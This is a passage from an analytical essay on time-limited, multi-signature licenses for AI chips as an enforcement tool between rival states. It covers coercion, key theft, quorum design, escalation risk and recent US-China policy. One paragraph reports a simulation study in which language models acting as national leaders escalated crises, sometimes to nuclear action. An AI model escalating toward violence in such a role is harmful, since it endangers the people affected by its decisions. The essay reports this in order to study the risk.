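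The value of a delay depends on what A can do with it. If A fears a model that can break into its networks, 270 days would give it time to fix many of the weaknesses the model could exploit and to organize sanctions with other states. Thirty days might be enough to protect the most important systems and hold one round of talks.

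## Who can refuse renewal, and the risk of coercion

A state that can stop a rival's chips over a treaty violation can also threaten to stop them over a tariff or a border dispute. The chip only checks whether a valid signature has arrived and has no information about why an issuer withheld one.

This leverage grows as the other side comes to depend on its licensed chips. When the agreement between A and B begins, B's accelerators might mostly serve researchers. Ten years later, hospitals may use them to read scans, banks to catch fraud and ministries to process benefit claims. A's rights under the treaty haven't changed, but a refusal would now do far more damage, so B would give up more to avoid one. Suppose, using invented figures, that B would lose $100 million for each day without its chips and need 60 days to restore its services some other way. B would then do better to accept any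 single demand that cost it less than $6 billion. Even if B gave in, A could make another demand at the next renewal.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this problem for updates to the rules that chips enforce, where one state could hold "the entire system hostage" by withholding its signature. The most dangerous case, according to the paper, is a state that has secretly unlocked its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and be the only one left with working hardware.

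A could hold up a renewal without openly refusing it, by saying that it needs another week of technical review or by asking for a list of B's customers first. Short licenses make enforcement faster, but they also leave B less time to find an alternative before it has to give in. B would have 4.5 days on average under the daily setting described earlier, compared with 52 days under the monthly one. Withholding a model key gives A less leverage than withholding chip licenses, because it stops only one model.

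### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

The United States and India had a dispute of this kind over nuclear fuel. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India promised to use only American fuel there and accepted safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a transition period, the act allowed countries other than the recognized nuclear-weapon states to get American reactor fuel only if they accepted international safeguards at all their nuclear sites, which India refused to do.

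India argued that the United States had promised fuel for the full 30 years and that a later American law couldn't add a condition to the agreement. Supporters of a cutoff replied that the 1974 test had changed the situation, and that an exception for India would weaken the new law everywhere else.

In May 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against two shipments of nuclear fuel to India, totaling 38 tons. President Carter overrode it, partly out of concern that a cutoff would lead India to consider itself free of its safeguards obligations at Tarapur. Congress could block the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The House did, by 298 to 98, but the Senate let them through by 48 to 46. In 1982 the US and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

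India had a serious reason to call the new US condition a breach of contract, even though the United States had a serious reason for imposing it. It could be just as hard to tell whether a refusal to renew chip licenses is enforcement or coercion. *International Security Applications* suggests that states write protections against abuse into their national laws or even constitutions. National law offers limited protection, however, since a national law changed the terms of supply for Tarapur. A refusal would also affect B sooner than it affected India, because a reactor can run for many months on one load of fuel.

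### Abuse, theft and loss of the keys

An issuer can abuse its key by refusing to renew the license of a party that has kept to the agreement, or by renewing the license of an ally that hasn't. Other people can also obtain the key, with different effects.

A thief who copies A's key can sign licenses that let chips run outside the agreement, but can't stop anyone's chips, because A still has the original key and can keep renewing licenses. Capturing the issuer is worse, because the new controller can both sign licenses and refuse to renew them. This could happen if a new regime seized A's signing center or a government took over a company that issues licenses.

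If the public key is part of the chip's circuit, as in Petrie's 2025 design, an issuer that loses every copy of its private key can't switch existing chips to a new one. Backups protect against this, but each is another copy that someone could steal. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. With five issuers and 20 batches, there would be 100 keys to protect, plus their backups.

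Requiring several signatures protects against theft, because a thief needs several keys. But it makes losing keys more dangerous, and its effect on abuse depends on how many of the issuers must sign.

### How many of five issuers must sign

Suppose five keyholders have one key each, and a license needs k of their five signatures. Blocking the license then takes 6 − k refusals. If all five must sign, any one keyholder can shut a party down. Blocking takes three refusals if three signatures are needed, and all five if one is enough.

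*International Security Applications* gives the number of votes needed to block a decision as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required to approve it. The correct number is n − k + 1. If approval requires three of five signatures, two refusals still leave three issuers who can sign, so blocking it takes three refusals.

The two right-hand columns below use invented probabilities. Each issuer is assumed to decide independently, with a 10% chance of refusing a party that has done nothing wrong and a 30% chance of signing for a proven violator, perhaps to protect its trade.

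| Signatures required | Refusals or lost keys that stop renewal | Stolen keys needed to forge a license | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a violator gets renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 83% |

Each step down the table makes abuse less likely but leniency toward violators more likely. Changing the quorum cannot reduce both risks, because a signature that helps renew an innocent party's license can also help renew a guilty party's.

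The calculation leaves out that B would always sign for itself. If one signature is enough, B can renew its own license forever. *International Security Applications* proposes one-signature licenses as a protection against abuse, since disabling anyone would take a consensus among the major states. Such licenses would work for a company or a small state that holds no key, but they would exempt the issuers, which are likely to be the states with the most dangerous models.

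The manufacturer could prevent this by building B's chips to accept only the other four issuers' keys. If three signatures were still required, B would need three of the other four states to sign, so any two of them could block renewal by refusing. This would only work if B couldn't get chips made for another state.

Real issuers would also vote in blocs. Suppose C usually sides with A, and D with B. With three signatures required, E decides every renewal the blocs dispute, so E can make demands and both blocs have a reason to bribe or threaten it. If E joined A's bloc, the three could shut down B and D whenever they liked. *International Security Applications* similarly notes that in a group of three, two members could collude to make demands of the third. It suggests that smaller states could hold one key together, which would give them a say without adding many issuers.

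According to the paper, major states will probably insist on a veto over new rules. A veto would protect each state from rules imposed by the others, such as one that slows a type of chip used mainly in that country, but it would also let the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. A veto over licenses, however, would let each state shut the others down. An agreement among five states could therefore require all five signatures to change the rules but only three to renew a license under them.

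Some people would not see this leverage as a defect. *International Security Applications* notes that a group able to hold up the system could demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or higher safety standards, though B's government would probably call such demands extortion.

### When an issuer doesn't answer

An issuer might stop signing renewals because of a coup, a cyberattack or a domestic dispute over who controls the key. If all five issuers must sign, losing one blocks renewal for everyone. If three must sign, renewals can continue without two of the issuers, but the remaining three must then all agree, so each gains a veto that the treaty did not give it.

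The treaty could name a deputy to sign renewals for an issuer that hasn't answered within, say, ten days. The deputy's key would need as much protection as the issuer's, and the parties would need a way to confirm that the issuer hadn't answered. An issuer that refuses renewal should have to say so publicly, so that the deputy doesn't overrule it by mistake.

A rule that silence means consent has to operate where licenses are signed, not on the chip, because the chip's owner could block an objection like any other stop command.

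### Renewing by default

Each issuer could keep its key in a sealed device that signs every license on schedule unless it receives proof that an agreed body has found a breach. B's chips would still stop without a license, but A could no longer stop them by doing nothing. The devices would have to sit outside the issuers' territory, or A could unplug its device. They would also be attractive targets, because anyone who compromised enough of them could issue licenses indefinitely.

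Automatic renewal makes refusal much less useful for enforcement, because A would have to win a vote before it could act, and B's allies could delay or defeat that vote. As a compromise, A could refuse immediately on stated grounds, but its device would start signing again after 30 days unless the agreed body upheld the refusal.

The effect of this compromise depends on the license length. Under the monthly setting, B's chips would run for at least 37 days after the refusal, so a 30-day refusal would expire before any chips stopped. Under the daily setting, the chips would be off for about 25 days. That might be long enough to enforce an inspection, but also to do serious harm if A had acted in bad faith.

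### Limiting what a refusal can stop

Baseline permissions ease the hostage problem by reducing what B would lose if A refused renewal. If a hospital's chips can always run its diagnostic software, A can't use the hospital to put pressure on B. Petrie and colleagues suggest an exemption for small clusters. To qualify, devices would have to confirm how many of them were connected, and that the cluster's link to the outside was too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster.

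A limit on cluster size would hinder large training runs more than the use of models that B had already trained. Suppose the baseline allowed clusters of 16 accelerators, and a restricted model fit on one cluster. After its licenses lapsed, B could divide a site with 100,000 accelerators into 6,250 clusters and run a copy of the model on each. An agreement aimed at models that can break into computer networks would need a much smaller limit, or an additional lock on the model itself.

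Petrie and colleagues warn that faults in a baseline would be hard to correct later. Unlike an ordinary ruleset, a baseline never expires, so the owner can't be forced to replace it. If B found a way to link thousands of supposedly small clusters, the other states could fix the fault in new chips but couldn't count on fixing it in B's existing ones. *International Security Applications* considers baselines very challenging for early versions of the technology and suggests adding them later. Chip owners would then have the least protection from abuse in the first years, when the issuers have no track record.

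The issuers could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as a medical model with specific safeguards or a common weather simulation. Petrie and colleagues imagine approving most popular models in this way, so that most chips that only run finished models would need no license, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models. Refusing B a license would then slow its research, but its hospitals could keep using approved models.

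But Petrie and colleagues point out that a model's dangers may become clear only years after its release. By then, nobody could withdraw a permanent approval. They also warn that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine the agreement. Permanent approval would also protect B less over time, because a hospital that wanted a better diagnostic model would need a new approval, and the issuers could ask for something in return. Approvals lasting five or ten years would ease the problem of dangers discovered late but bring back the need for renewal.

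Another safeguard is to prevent issuers from knowing whose chip they are licensing. Petrie and colleagues discuss this for chips that work only near trusted servers, called landmarks. A landmark could disable a particular device by not answering its messages, so they suggest making the messages anonymous. Anonymous license requests would similarly stop A from singling out B, but they would also stop A from refusing B a license after a real violation.

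Publishing records of licenses would weaken enforcement less. A signed license proves that the issuer approved a device, so a public log could reveal favoritism, for example if A refused to renew B's licenses over a missed inspection but renewed an ally's after a similar one. B would also need signed receipts for its requests, or A could claim that B never applied. These records would help other states decide whom to blame, though they wouldn't restart any chips. They could also help when a state hides chips and claims to have lost them, a problem described in *International Security Applications*. If the issuers could prove they had licensed none of the missing chips, the other parties would have less reason to worry. The log would have to conceal some details, because a full one would show how many accelerators each state was running.

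### When each side renews the other's licenses

In the opening example, A and B each sign the other's licenses, so if one refuses to sign, the other can refuse too. *International Security Applications* describes a version for two or more blocs, each able to disable much of the others' AI hardware. It predicts that they would use this power rarely, mainly as leverage in negotiations. It compares the arrangement to a less explosive form of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposed balance in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI.

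The idea is much older than computers. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described the nuclear balance as a modern form of the ancient exchange of hostages. Each side leaves its population exposed to the other's weapons, so each has a reason to keep the peace even if it doesn't trust the other. This works only if neither side can take back or protect its hostages.

The economist Oliver Williamson studied hostages in business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that builds specialized equipment for one customer loses its investment if the customer cancels. The customer can make its promise believable by handing over something it will lose if it breaks the contract. But the supplier may then be tempted to provoke or invent a breach to keep the hostage, so a good hostage is something the customer values that is nearly worthless to the supplier. Williamson gives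 the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and would do better to hand over the one his rival is less likely to want to keep.

By this standard, licenses are better hostages than chips. If A held B's accelerators in a warehouse, it could seize and use them, but refusing to renew B's licenses gives A no extra computing power. A may still benefit from refusing, because the two are rivals in AI and B's research would stop. The closer their race, the more A has to gain from a false accusation. To deter A, the threat of B refusing A's renewals in return has to outweigh that gain.

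Coercion can be unprofitable when both sides depend equally on renewal. Suppose A demands a concession from B, and a standoff would last 30 days and cost each side $100 million a day, or $3 billion each. A would risk the standoff only for a concession worth more than $3 billion, and B would concede only if that cost it less than $3 billion. If the concession is worth as much to A as it costs B, no demand meets both conditions. Now suppose 90% of A's computing power needs no license, so A would lose only $300 million. Any demand worth between $300 million and $3 billion could then succeed.

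Dependence can become unequal in several ways after the parties sign. A might build its own unlicensed chips, secretly unlock its existing ones, or use AI less in its economy than B does. A's licenses might also expire later than B's. If A's chips have 67 days left and B's have 37, A can refuse to renew B's licenses and keep running its own chips for 30 days after B's stop. The parties could reduce this risk by exchanging licenses of equal length at the same time, in small batches.

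Even if a halt caused both sides equal economic losses, it might not put equal pressure on them. If A is ahead in AI, the halt deprives A of progress that B wasn't going to make anyway. *International Security Applications* predicts that lagging states would use a mutual veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A leader might accept a mutual veto if it feared an attack or a catastrophe more than it valued its lead, but otherwise it would have little reason to sign.

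### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

In 2025, Chinese officials raised the possibility that the United States could already disable ordinary AI chips remotely. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. The regulator gave no technical evidence in its announcement that the H20 contained such a function.

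Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. In a blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He distinguished such a switch from optional software that lets owners locate or wipe their devices.

Outsiders can't easily verify Nvidia's denial, because it is hard to prove that a closed design has no hidden function. This is one reason Petrie and colleagues want licensing hardware to be open source. The denial also covered only the chips as they were at the time. Under Petrie's 2024 proposal, a manufacturer could add a license check to existing chips through a firmware update, although an owner who expected this could decline the update. So China could have reason to worry about future control even if everything Nvidia said was true.

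### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals behind this suspicion include the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill is about finding smuggled chips and doesn't call for expiring licenses. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, supporters say it would make American technology harder to steal and deny adversaries computing power. Better security could also allow larger shipments to partner countries, according to the bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Huizenga as *Chip Security Act* (2025).

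The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft amendment from July 2025, says that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This only partly reassures buyers, because the clause doesn't forbid a kill switch and a buyer might worry about what a later Secretary would choose to require.

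The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). Rehman (2026) quotes the bill's main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, exported AI chips would need a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits or location checks based on signals from the chip could satisfy this requirement. The Secretary could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, which Rehman calculates might take about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticizes the bill for being too slow and for not requiring surprise inspections, which is the opposite of what a worried buyer would object to.

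Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the legislation, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

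The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On November 11, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill already included it, and that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating revised language and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On December 3, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the chip bills as under consideration.

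Critics abroad may care more about who controls the mechanism than about the exact wording. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that tracking chips and disabling them remotely would transfer enormous power to the United States. Kellerman compares this to rumors that the F-35, an American fighter jet flown by many allies, contains a kill switch. The jet has no kill switch, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States can withhold. American firms similarly dominate AI chip design, though much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere.

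If only Washington controlled the license, the buyer would have nothing comparable to withhold, and this unequal dependence would defeat an exchange of hostages. Kellerman expects Washington's leverage to fade if China develops its own alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and notes that the prospect of a remote shutdown gives other countries another reason to develop their own.

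## How a refusal could escalate into conflict

A standoff over licenses could end in force, from a cyberattack on the issuer to a military strike. A government might attack because it misreads the other, or, even without a misreading, because it expects to be weaker once its chips stop working.

### From the first threat to the lapse date

Suppose A and B use the monthly setting described earlier, so B's 10,000 chips stop working between 37 and 67 days after a refusal. The hypothetical crisis below begins on the day B turns away an inspection team.

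| Day | What happens | How A could misread B | How B could misread A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B cites a security alert and turns the inspectors away. A gives B ten days to admit them. | A real alert looks like an excuse to hide a violation | A demand about one inspection looks like the first of many |
| 1 to 9 | B moves essential services to machines that need no license. A repairs weak points in its networks. | B seems to be preparing to leave the agreement | A seems to be preparing for a fight |
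| 10 | A refuses renewal, and B refuses A's in return. All chips keep working. | B's calm looks like acceptance | The refusal looks like a bluff |
| 47 | B's chips begin to stop, about 333 a day. | An offer of talks looks like stalling | A's slow reply looks like a decision to cripple B |
| 77 | B's last chips stop. | A military alert in B looks like preparation for an attack | An attack by A seems most likely now, when B is weakest |

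Under the daily setting, B's last chip would stop five days after the refusal, which would leave the two governments much less time to correct a mistake.

A technical fault can look like a refusal. Suppose an accidental outage stops A's signing center in one week out of 1,000. In a calm week, B might think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that A would deliberately stop signing and call it a fault. If renewals then stopped, B would put the chance of a disguised refusal at about 9%. In a crisis, B might put the weekly chance that A would attempt a disguised refusal at 5%, and would then think the same stoppage was 98% likely to be deliberate. A's denial wouldn't help much, because A would also deny a deliberate refusal.

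A could offer better evidence that an outage is real by signing both states' licenses in the same batch, with the same equipment, so that a fault would stop A's renewals too. B would still need to know that A hadn't stored more licenses than B had, since A could otherwise fake an outage and keep running on its stored licenses after B's ran out.

B could also interpret a refusal as the start of a war. If B's armed forces use licensed chips to study satellite images or plan supplies, an attacker would want to disable those chips first. A might be refusing only because of the missed inspection. But A would expect B to retaliate and would put its own forces on alert, and B would see both the refusal and the alert.

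An attack on the issuer could set A and B against each other even if neither had done anything wrong. If a third state disabled A's signing center, the licenses on B's chips would expire just as they would after a refusal. A might blame B for the attack, while B might suspect A of inventing it. B would have little reason to destroy the center, because its own chips depend on A's signature, but a strong reason to copy A's key. If A found an intruder in its network, it might be unable to tell whether the intruder meant to copy the key or destroy the center. Christopher LaRoche raises a similar problem about AI agents that break into another country's infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he wrote it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

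### Why a state might act before its chips stop

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He offers two main explanations for why states may not reach it. First, they have private information about their strength and intentions and reasons to misrepresent it, as A would if it disguised a refusal as a fault. Second, they may see an acceptable settlement but have no way to guarantee that they will keep to it later, a situation Fearon calls a commitment problem.

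Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) connects such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A state about to become weaker knows that its rival will be able to demand more later. The rival may promise restraint, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once power has shifted.

A lapse date could create this kind of shift. Suppose B has a 0.5 chance of prevailing in a conflict with A today and a 0.3 chance after its chips stop. Winning is worth 1 to B, losing is worth 0, and fighting subtracts 0.15 from B's payoff either way. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If B waits and accepts a peaceful settlement that reflects its later strength, it gets 0.3, so it does better to fight now. If baseline permissions instead keep enough of B's chips running that its later chance is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.4 and B does better to wait. In general, B gains by fighting early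 if the lapse would reduce its chance of prevailing by more than fighting subtracts from its payoff.

The settlement after the lapse matters as much as the chips do. The example assumes that A would give B a share equal to B's chance of winning. A could instead offer only what B would get by fighting late, which is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, or 0.25 with baseline permissions. Both are below 0.35, so baseline permissions would no longer be enough to make B wait.

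The example also treats the lapse as certain. If the two sides settle in time with probability r, letting B keep its full strength, waiting is worth 0.5r + 0.3(1 − r), which exceeds 0.35 when r is above 25%. B might therefore hold back even without baseline permissions if it saw a reasonable prospect of a deal.

All the numbers are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of how much losing licensed chips would change a military balance. If A's chips stopped at the same time, B's relative position might hardly change. Between two nuclear powers, the cost of fighting could be far above 0.15, so only a much larger drop would make an attack worthwhile. The example also leaves out allies, domestic politics and leaders who misjudge their chances.

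Expiring licenses do offer a way around the commitment problem, because A can't recall a license it has already issued. As part of a settlement, A could hand over six months of licenses at once. B could rely on them without trusting A, but A would give up the power to refuse renewal during those months.

The best-known countdown of this kind began in July 1941, when the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off most of Japan's oil imports. Japan went to war that December, partly because its leaders saw their oil reserves running down. But fear of a future disadvantage doesn't always lead to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither attack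 took place.

License length affects how suddenly B would lose computing power. With monthly licenses and evenly spread expiry dates, the decline would take 30 days, while with daily licenses nearly all of B's computing power would disappear within one day. Shorter licenses let B compute less after a refusal, but they produce the kind of sudden shift that Powell considers dangerous. A longer grace period would delay the loss without making it more gradual.

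A restricted model could make the deadline more dangerous. If the model is B's best tool for breaking into A's networks and will stop working on a known date, B has a reason to use it before then.

### Refusal compared with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues assume the opposite, that rivals will have no agreed way to stop each other's AI projects. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, the balance of sabotage threats mentioned earlier. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then physical attacks and wider hostilities.

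Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this deterrence exists by default because sabotage is fairly easy and defense is hard. They estimate, for example, that putting a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something bigger. They mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make the balance more stable. They also propose chips that need periodic authorization, but to counter smuggling.

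A refusal would be easier to interpret than covert sabotage because A can announce it, give the reason and say what B must do to end it. Covert sabotage works by looking like an accidental failure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. The same unpredictability could lead a state to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

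After a refusal, B knows roughly when its chips will stop and can plan to act first. Sabotage, such as a surprise cyberattack, can come without that warning, although B might strike early if it expected an attack. Sabotage can also reach unlicensed chips, so A might turn to it if a refusal failed.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the deterrence proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is a weak analogy to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas the proposal would have states attack first to stop a project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to observe a rival's progress reliably, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

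*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats the proposal as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, but its account of verification points to the same difficulty. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

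Refusal avoids part of this problem if A bases it on a missed inspection. If A based it on secret intelligence about a forbidden training run, refusal would be as open to error as sabotage, though the error would be much easier to undo.

The argument that refusal lowers the risk of war depends on this reversibility. A government that would otherwise have to choose between accepting a violation and bombing a data center could refuse to renew licenses while it negotiates. Refusal also kills nobody directly if essential services keep running.

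The opposing argument is that governments will refuse renewal too readily because it is easy. Suppose A would resort to sabotage once in ten years, with a 20% chance of starting a war. If A instead refused renewal once a year, and each refusal had a 3% chance of leading to war, the risk over ten years would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. For the risk to be no higher than with sabotage, each refusal could have at most about a 2.2% chance of leading to war. These figures are also invented, but they show that a comparison of the two must include how often each would happen. How often A refused would depend largely on how much refusal harmed A, which is an argument for making A's own chips equally dependent on B.

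### What the safeguards would cost

Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms limits from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Several safeguards against escalation are confidence-building measures, but some of them also weaken enforcement because they let B compute for longer. The table estimates how much extra computation B could do with 10,000 chips that together perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, the figure from the earlier example.

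| Safeguard | Illustrative version | Extra computation for B |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Renewals continue for 14 days after A announces a refusal | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Gradual reduction | Chips run at 75%, 50% and 25% for ten days each before they stop | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Exemptions | 2% of chips never stop | 6.9 × 10^21 a day |
| Advance notice of maintenance | A issues licenses beforehand to cover a two-day outage | Up to 6.9 × 10^23 |
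| Hotline | A must call B and wait two days before refusing | 6.9 × 10^23; none if A needn't wait |

A notice period would delay the shutdown most, in relative terms, when licenses are short. Under the daily setting, 14 days' notice would extend B's average running time from 4.5 days to 18.5. The two governments would have two more weeks to settle while B was still at full strength. In the earlier example, B would do better to wait if the extra time raised the chance of a settlement above 25%. But notice also gives B time to prepare an attack or unlock its chips. With monthly licenses, a notice period adds less because the chips already run for at least 37 days, and requiring A to announce a refusal on the day it makes one would be enough.

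Gradual reduction would lose slightly more computation than the notice period but would remove the sudden drop. B could see whether A demanded more as B's position weakened. Whether this prevents an early attack depends on what B values. B may tolerate each small cut if it values what it can do during those 30 days, but if only the final balance matters to B, it still compares 0.35 with 0.3. Slower chips also do little to limit a model that B has already trained.

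Exemptions for military warning and essential services would address the most dangerous misreading, in which a state that lost its ability to detect missile launches might assume that missiles were coming. Exempting 200 of 10,000 chips would do little to help a state train a new model, because a training run of 10^25 operations would take about four years on those chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, exempting the same 2% would allow that run to finish in about five months. The exemption is riskier if A fears an existing model, because 200 chips might be plenty to run it.

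B is unlikely to let A inspect its missile-warning software, so A couldn't easily confirm what the exempt chips were doing. The agreement could instead limit how many chips are exempt. It could also keep warning systems off licensed hardware, but inspectors would then have to account for a set of secret, unlicensed chips. In a related suggestion about sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use inspections to tell threatening projects from data centers that only serve consumers.

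A could easily give advance notice of maintenance. If A announced an outage a month ahead and supplied licenses to cover it, B would have no reason to mistake it for a refusal. But A would lose the ability to stop B's chips during the two-day outage. Advance notice also wouldn't help with unplanned faults, which are the most likely to alarm B.

A hotline would let A explain a fault within minutes, and it would not weaken enforcement unless the agreement made A wait for an answer. B would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, so a call would be more useful if A could send evidence, such as proof that A's own renewals had also failed.

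### The US-China incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel that resembles such a hotline. Both governments put it in writing after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a White House fact sheet issued on September 25 announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described the channel in similar words. The governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

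It wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. In comments to the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side. A and B would have to settle similar questions in an agreement on licenses, such as how many hours of failed renewals require a call.

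On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

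According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks includes that understanding. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media also reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

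Human control would matter in a dispute over licenses because an expiry date puts officials under time pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer ones.

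An existing channel can also close when the parties most need it. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two countries' meetings on military safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. If A and B suspended their hotline in a similar dispute, the licenses on their chips would keep running down. The agreement could require them to keep the hotline open while any license was in force.

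Nothing announced in Washington or Shenzhen involves expiring licenses. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the meeting, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

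## How a party could prepare to leave, and how others would notice

Refusing to renew gains state A time only if state B can't quickly replace what it has lost. Before relying on refusal, A would want to estimate how long it would take B to find a way to run a restricted model, or its chips in general, without A's signature. Nuclear negotiators estimate a similar period, which they call breakout time.

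### Breakout time for uranium and for AI

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* defines breakout time as the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts that amount at about 27 kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service (2023) says breakout time depends on a country's capacity to enrich uranium and on the stockpile it starts with. A country whose uranium is already partly enriched has less enrichment left to do.

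For expiring licenses, breakout time is the time from a state's decision to leave until the restricted capability works without renewal. B's unlicensed chips are like enrichment capacity in the nuclear case, because they determine how fast B can train a new model. Saved-up licenses and readable weights are like the stockpile, because they are work B has done in advance.

A large enough stockpile can reduce breakout time to zero. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, judged that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium to be sure of making a nuclear explosive. But the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the usual definition of breakout covers only the material. A country would still have to turn the uranium into metal, build the device and fit it to a missile. Thielmann therefore proposes also estimating "effective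 breakout", the time needed to build a credible arsenal.

Both distinctions carry over to AI. If B has kept readable weights but all its chips need licenses, it has the equivalent of weapons material but no working weapon. If it also has a few hundred chips that don't need licenses, it can run the model immediately, though perhaps not enough copies to matter in a conflict.

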